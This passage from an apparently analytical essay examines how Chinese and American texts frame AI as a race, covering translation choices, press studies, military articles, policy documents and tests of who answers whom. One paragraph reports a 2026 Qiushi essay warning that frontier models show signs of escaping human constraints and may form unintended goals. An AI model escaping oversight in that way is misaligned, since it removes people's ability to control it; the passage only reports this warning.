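A researcher who translated CSET's word list directly would miss 博弈, which is common in Chinese writing about great powers, and would pick up many school contests. CSET's 20-character rule would also need changing, because most Chinese words have only one or two characters, so 20 characters would cover a whole clause.

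No published study appears to have measured how often Chinese texts about AI use each term. A single essay can contain most of them. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a survey of the state of AI for Chinese readers, Zhou Li (周力, 2026) describes governments and companies in fierce 竞逐, calls language models the focus of AI 竞争, says the model 竞赛 keeps escalating, and warns that places with expensive electricity may fall behind in the infrastructure 竞赛.

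Zhou Li ranks models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu against those from Anthropic and OpenAI, then treats the results as evidence that the gap between China and the United States is narrowing. This is plainly race framing, but many of the competitors are companies. A coder would struggle to say whether the passage concerns rivalry between companies or between states, a problem that CSET's competition frame also had.

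Translators can also make a vaguer Chinese text sound like a race. In its 2017 plan, China set the goal of becoming 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "main" or "major". One English version of the goal is "the world's primary AI innovation centre", which would require China to overtake the United States. A video from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN used "a global AI innovation center", which would not.

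The opposite can happen too. If a translator renders 地缘政治博弈 as "geopolitical dynamics", the rivals disappear.

### Hopes and risks in the Chinese press

Studies of Chinese media have mostly examined how positive the coverage is and who appears in it. Three communication researchers compared about 140,000 articles on AI published from 2015 to 2018 on People's Daily Online and WeChat, a messaging app where companies, government agencies, journalists and private authors publish articles. They expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view, but found the two sources similar. Technology companies and government bodies dominated both, and most articles discussed AI's economic potential in very positive terms.

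The researchers used software to help group topics into frames and compared counts of positive and negative words. They found no prevalent topic about social or ethical concerns in People's Daily Online. The similarity between People's Daily Online and WeChat does not show that the Chinese public agreed with the party. WeChat is also censored, and many of its most active accounts belong to organisations with something to sell or announce. A positive article about AI's economic potential may also have nothing to do with a rival.

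Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, found livelier debate about AI ethics on two Chinese social media platforms. Participants included scholars, people from the industry, journalists and members of the public. The two findings are compatible because Mao and Shi-Kupfer selected discussions that were already about ethics. They showed that such debate existed but did not measure its share of the total discussion.

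Chinese journalists also investigate AI. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* mentions dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work. *Scrutinizing algorithms* (2024) examines how reporters manage to do such critical work under an authoritarian government. Frequent AI race rhetoric in People's Daily would therefore not establish how Chinese journalists in general write about the race.

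Regional newspapers also differ in how they cover AI. *The representation of artificial intelligence in China's regional media* (Smirnova, Ilchenko and Ju, 2026) compared 343 texts from 2024 in two of them. Dazhong Daily, from the industrial province of Shandong, mainly treated AI as a tool for modernising factories and carrying out government policy. Yangcheng Evening News, from the export hub of Guangdong, wrote more about international technology trends and the market. Neither newspaper's coverage centred on beating the United States, although an interest in world markets could easily include that goal.

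Smirnova and colleagues used two measures that would suit a study of race framing. The first, TF-IDF, gives a high score to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. The second, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log [share of texts with both words ÷ (share with the first × share with the second)]

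A positive score means that the words occur together more often than chance would predict. A researcher could use it to check whether 竞争 (competition) in Chinese AI news tends to occur with 美国 (the United States) or with 市场 (the market). This would help separate talk of beating the United States from ordinary business news. Nobody seems to have made that separation for the Chinese press.

### Messages for Chinese and for foreign readers

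On 17 August 2026, People's Daily printed two columns about AI on its front page, laid out like the couplets that Chinese families hang beside their doors. In the left column, the newspaper promised Chinese readers that AI would develop in a beneficial, safe and fair way, and in the right it described China helping poorer countries to close the technology gap. China Media Project (2026) interprets the page as claiming legitimacy for the party's approach to AI at home and abroad.

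However, both columns appeared in a Chinese newspaper for Chinese readers, so the story about helping the world also gave the domestic public a flattering picture of their country's standing. Researchers who want to compare messages for domestic and foreign audiences should sort texts by their likely readers rather than by whether they discuss domestic or foreign affairs.

One domestic text urges speed without mentioning a competitor. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can travel great distances in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. In *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道*, the state news agency Xinhua (新华社, 2026) explained that development requires speed, but a horse without reins may run wild. Stone would probably classify this as a Journey metaphor because the horse has no rival.

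CGTN's English-language videos were more openly competitive, at least in earlier years. In March 2021 a researcher searched for "Artificial Intelligence" on the broadcaster's YouTube channel and studied the first 50 results, posted from 2016 onwards. Because China blocks YouTube, the main audience was foreign. The researcher looked for emotions in the words and pictures, and found that hope, pride and fear had different uses:

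- Hope presented China as a serious competitor that was catching up with the United States.
- Pride accompanied lists of achievements, such as China's 37% share of the world's AI patent applications in 2018, against 25% for the United States.
- Fear mostly belonged to other people. One host asked whether the United States was "suddenly losing confidence in itself". The videos also discussed fears about jobs and privacy.

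One presenter in 2018 described China as "eager to join the race to become the world's leading AI power", then asked whether it could win. This is race framing, because the question presupposes a race, like the phrase "this race" in the American action plan. But the researcher found that the videos did not present the race as one that somebody had to lose. One Chinese academic avoided race framing, telling viewers that "No country can ever monopolize AI development".

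The videos also differed on whether China was behind, level or ahead. The study does not count how many videos presented each view, so it cannot show which was most common. YouTube's search ranking determined which 50 videos came first, and a different ranking might have brought up less dramatic ones.

The tone was different in 2026, possibly in part because Donald Trump visited Beijing in May and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. A People's Daily commentary the following month said the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain". *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports that the commentary accused "some people" in the United States of a "zero-sum mentality". The commentary accepted that the countries were competing, but argued that competition and cooperation could coexist.

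In an English article on 25 June, People's Daily Online (2026) accused American lobbyists, companies and politicians of spreading a false story about a "China AI threat". The experts it quoted called this an old story in a new form, used to justify sanctions and protect American firms' market share. But People's Daily Online also boasted that China held more AI patents than any other country and had over 6,000 AI companies. One of the quoted experts, Chen Qi of Tsinghua University, called competition between the two countries understandable.

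Offering to cooperate can be a way of competing. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis describes Chinese diplomacy on AI as an effort to rewrite global rules and win support in the Global South for state control of technology. If so, a writer may reject a race to build the best model while still competing for influence over who sets the rules. A codebook that covers only technological leadership would miss this competition over rules.

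### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

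Translators usually render 智能爆发 as "intelligence explosion", the term for AI rapidly improving itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers understand the Chinese term more loosely, as a burst of progress. It also reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others might read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The essay did not call for slowing down.

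Qing Yuan did not describe AI as a race. In the passage on rivalry, Qing Yuan wrote of fierce geopolitical 博弈 and accused "individual countries" of imposing repeated rounds of export controls, splitting the industry's supply chains and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. The United States is the obvious target, but the passage does not name it. A search for "United States" near 竞争 or 竞赛 would therefore miss one of the clearest complaints about American AI policy in a recent party text.

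The essay is also an odd case for scholars of securitisation because Qing Yuan treats AI as a possible threat to human survival but also condemns 泛安全化, the habit of turning everything into a security issue. The two positions are consistent if the threat is to everybody and the answer is cooperation. This resembles the macrosecuritisation that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found among scientists, except that a party journal also has an interest in ending the export controls.

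On 27 November the journal's website republished parts of the essay as two shorter articles. One (求是网, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, 2026) repeated the warning about survival. The other (求是网, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, 2026) urged countries to abandon the "博弈 mindset" that treats AI as a tool or weapon. Neither included the complaint about export controls. A corpus containing all three texts would include the survival warning twice and the export-control complaint once, even though the same author made both points.

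### Military specialists and the United States

Chinese military writers are more direct. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, covers 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 and held in CNKI, China's largest academic database. All have both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in their titles. Their authors were mostly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The study combines a reading of every article with software that counts words and finds which ones appear next to each other.

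The United States appeared in 90 of the 140 articles and was named more often than all other countries combined. Little was written on the subject until 2015. Interest grew after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to preserve America's military advantage with new technology, and after AlphaGo's victories at Go. The most cited article in the set explains how AlphaGo works and what it might mean for military decisions.

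In 2017 Wang Li, of the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, wrote that the world's military powers believed that "the future arms race is an intelligent race". Wang concluded that China urgently needed to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, had warned more strongly in 2016 that China might never recover from falling behind in AI, because a war might come first. Hu contrasted this with mechanised forces and information technology, where China had been able to catch up gradually.

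Hu's argument is close to the American idea that whoever is ahead at the decisive moment wins for good. Wang's article also resembles American lobbying, since a defence company stands to gain if the government agrees it must hurry. The study quotes both in English translation, so readers cannot check whether Wang wrote 军备竞赛 ("arms race") or a milder term.

Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforming the armed forces on the basis of vague ideas about AI could cause "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but such caution was rare in the 140 articles.

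The Lancaster study concludes that Chinese specialists mostly wanted to narrow the gap with the United States, whereas American speakers feared losing a race. The finding about Chinese specialists is well supported. The contrast with Americans is weaker because the study compares Chinese academic articles with American political speech and headlines. American military journals might likewise contain more about particular weapons and less about victory.

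Counting mentions of the United States also has a limit, since Chinese authors may have discussed it often partly because its government publishes so much about its military plans online. The search over-represented enthusiasts, as people who doubt that AI will change war are less likely to write articles about it. These limits make the quoted passages a poor guide to how most Chinese officers think, though they do not cast doubt on the passages themselves.

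The set ends in 2022, when Chinese authors had good reason to think they were behind. By September 2026, Zhou Li could point to a Chinese model that ranked fourth on a general ranking and first on some coding tests. An author who wrote in 2020 about catching up might now write about staying level or getting ahead.

### Government plans compared

Two researchers compared 16 American policy documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden years with 32 Chinese ones, four national and 28 local. They used TF-IDF to find each document's most distinctive words, counted how often certain terms appeared, and scored the emotional tone with Google's software.

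The American documents mentioned China more often over time, and in increasingly hostile terms. A 2016 Obama White House report on AI and the economy mentioned China three times, once to say that Chinese students were better at mathematics. The full 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentioned China 205 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references in a report from the same commission, so the two teams must have used different texts or different counting rules.

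The Chinese documents hardly mentioned America. Among the national ones, only a paper on technical standards mentioned it, eight times and usually together with the European Union or Japan. The two mentions in local plans were of a medical centre in Cleveland and Utah State University. The most prominent terms in the documents were about innovation, industry and applications. The researchers concluded that China seemed "content to work quietly" towards AI leadership, with little explicit talk of competition.

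This is the best evidence that Chinese policy documents use less race framing than American ones, but it probably overstates the difference. The 2017 plan calls AI a new focus of international competition (国际竞争) and says "major developed countries" treat it as a way to increase their competitiveness and protect their security. The United States is obviously one of those countries, but a count of the word "America" would miss this implied reference to it as a rival.

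The documents also had different purposes. Congress had set up the American commission to advise on national security, so it was bound to discuss adversaries. Most of the Chinese texts were plans for industry. A fairer comparison would use military documents from both countries, but the Chinese armed forces publish far less.

The researchers found more than 400 passages in the 28 local plans that closely resembled a 2017 national action plan, some copied word for word, so the plans are not 28 independent confirmations. When local officials did think about rivals, these were often other Chinese provinces. The central government encourages regions to compete for the best results, so 竞争 ("competition") in a provincial plan may refer to competition with other provinces.

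### Who answers whom?

If the American and Chinese governments each respond to the other's language, a study of only one side will miss part of the explanation. One researcher traced both governments' narratives about their relationship from 2000 to 2023. The American texts included national security strategies, presidential speeches and reports to Congress. The Chinese texts were white papers, party congress reports and Xinhua news, all in English.

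For most of the 2000s and early 2010s, the American and Chinese governments both wrote that they could compete and cooperate at the same time. In 2017 the Trump administration announced that "great power competition returned". American officials then increasingly described a struggle between democracies and autocracies, which President Biden made a central theme. They also presented technology as a tool of authoritarian rule.

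Chinese texts from about 2016 increasingly blamed the United States for the competition. They accepted that great powers compete, which Xinhua called "natural" in 2018, but said that Washington had chosen to make the competition destructive. By 2020 Xinhua was accusing the United States of defending its "digital hegemony", and in 2021 of building a "digital iron curtain". The 2026 People's Daily commentary reuses this image in the phrase "AI Iron Curtain".

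Some of these exchanges are easy to trace because one side quoted the other. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the State Department, described the rivalry with China as a fight with "a really different civilization". Chinese state media condemned the remark and returned to it for years. Xinhua also reported that Xi objected to Biden's talk of democracy against autocracy when they met in Bali in 2022. In the other direction, the American commission on AI recommended in 2021 that the government counter "the narrative of China's technological dominance".

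The study shows that each government noticed and answered what the other said, but not how much of either government's language consisted of such answers. The choice of sources probably makes Chinese replies look more common than they were, since officials writing in English for foreigners have more reason to rebut American claims than officials writing in Chinese for provincial governors.

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* studies the same question statistically, using its Gemini-labelled documents from 2001 to 2025. Its daily data show that Washington's language became lastingly adversarial in March 2018 and Beijing's in May 2019. It also finds that confrontational American statements predict later Chinese hostility, while Chinese statements about nationalism, China's capabilities or its interests do not.

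A standard test of this kind starts by predicting Chinese hostility from its own recent past, since a hostile week tends to follow another hostile week. The researcher then adds earlier American statements to see whether the prediction improves. In its simplest form:

Hostility now = constant + *b* × earlier hostility + *c* × earlier American statements + error

If *c* is reliably above zero, American statements help predict later Chinese language, even after accounting for earlier Chinese language. Economists call this Granger causality, but it tests only prediction, not causation.

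The main reason for doubt is that harsh American statements and actions against China tended to come at the same time. In March 2018 President Trump ordered tariffs on Chinese goods. In May 2019 trade talks broke down, he raised tariffs again, and the Commerce Department put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist. Chinese writers could have been responding to the tariffs and the blacklist, and might have written much the same if American officials had imposed them without harsh rhetoric. To separate the effects of the statements from those of the actions, a researcher would have to compare Chinese responses to harsh statements that came with sanctions and to equally harsh ones that did not.

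The order of publication can also mislead. American politicians and officials speak freely and often, while Chinese outlets may wait for instructions on a sensitive subject. If both governments reacted to the same event, the Chinese reaction could regularly appear later and look like a reply. Daily data would also show a sudden burst of American criticism more clearly than a ten-year rise in the Chinese leadership's confidence. That the three Chinese themes failed to predict hostility is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

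The dates also depend on Google's Gemini recognising hostility equally well in both countries' documents. American officials tend to name China, while Chinese writers often complain about "some people" or "individual countries", as People's Daily and Qing Yuan did in 2026. If Gemini missed these indirect attacks more often than direct ones, the date given for Beijing's turn would be too late, and Washington would look even more like the side that started it.

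The finding is about the whole US-Chinese relationship, including trade, Taiwan and human rights. The exchange over AI seems to have begun earlier and gone in both directions. In October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, and Chinese military writers took them as a sign that America was making AI a national strategy. China published its own plan in July 2017, and foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled the American documents. In 2018 the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, urged Trump to adopt a national strategy, arguing that America was not keeping pace with China's plans. Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI in February 2019.

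At each step, officials or specialists used the other country's plans as a reason to act. Either government might have acted anyway, since AI was advancing quickly and many other countries wrote strategies in the same years. It is hard to say who started the AI race, because China copied an American plan before Washington became generally hostile, and the United States then treated the result as a challenge.

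### Is race framing mainly Western?

A commentary in China-US Focus claims that the West sees China as a strategic competitor in AI, while China sees itself as a defender of global AI security. This is partly right as a description of official texts. Chinese policy documents rarely name the United States, and recent party articles for foreign readers present the rivalry as Washington's doing. Race framing with one named opponent and a call for victory is easier to find in American government texts than in Chinese ones.

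Chinese specialists and commentators also describe AI as a contest. Military authors, writing in Chinese for one another, discussed the danger of falling permanently behind. Zhou Li freely used 竞赛 ("race" or "contest") in an essay for a domestic audience. Even CGTN, which presents China to foreigners, raised the question of whether China would win. Official and specialist writing in China may differ as much as Chinese and American writing do.

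Some Chinese scholars assume that China and the United States are rivals in AI but do not describe a race that one country must win. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* argues that people should not judge AI's future by benchmark rankings alone, and that the two countries should cooperate on safety "even amid strategic competition". Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, told the Chinese news site Guancha.cn that more American pressure on Chinese models would backfire by leading China to stop chasing closed American models and compete through an open-source ecosystem instead.

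Chinese AI companies may also have a different goal from American ones. Jacquesthibs has the impression that they now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they could compete hard in the market without believing, as some anxious Americans do, that whoever builds superintelligence first will control the world. This is only one observer's impression, and Chinese executives may change their minds as quickly as American ones did.

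The claim cannot be tested yet for ordinary Chinese news. The large study of WeChat and People's Daily Online ended in 2018 and mainly described optimism and economic potential. Nobody appears to have published a human-checked yearly count of 竞赛, 博弈 and related terms in Chinese-language AI coverage. A useful count would separate domestic and foreign editions and apply the same definition to American texts of the same kind, so that a party newspaper is not compared with a Senate speech.
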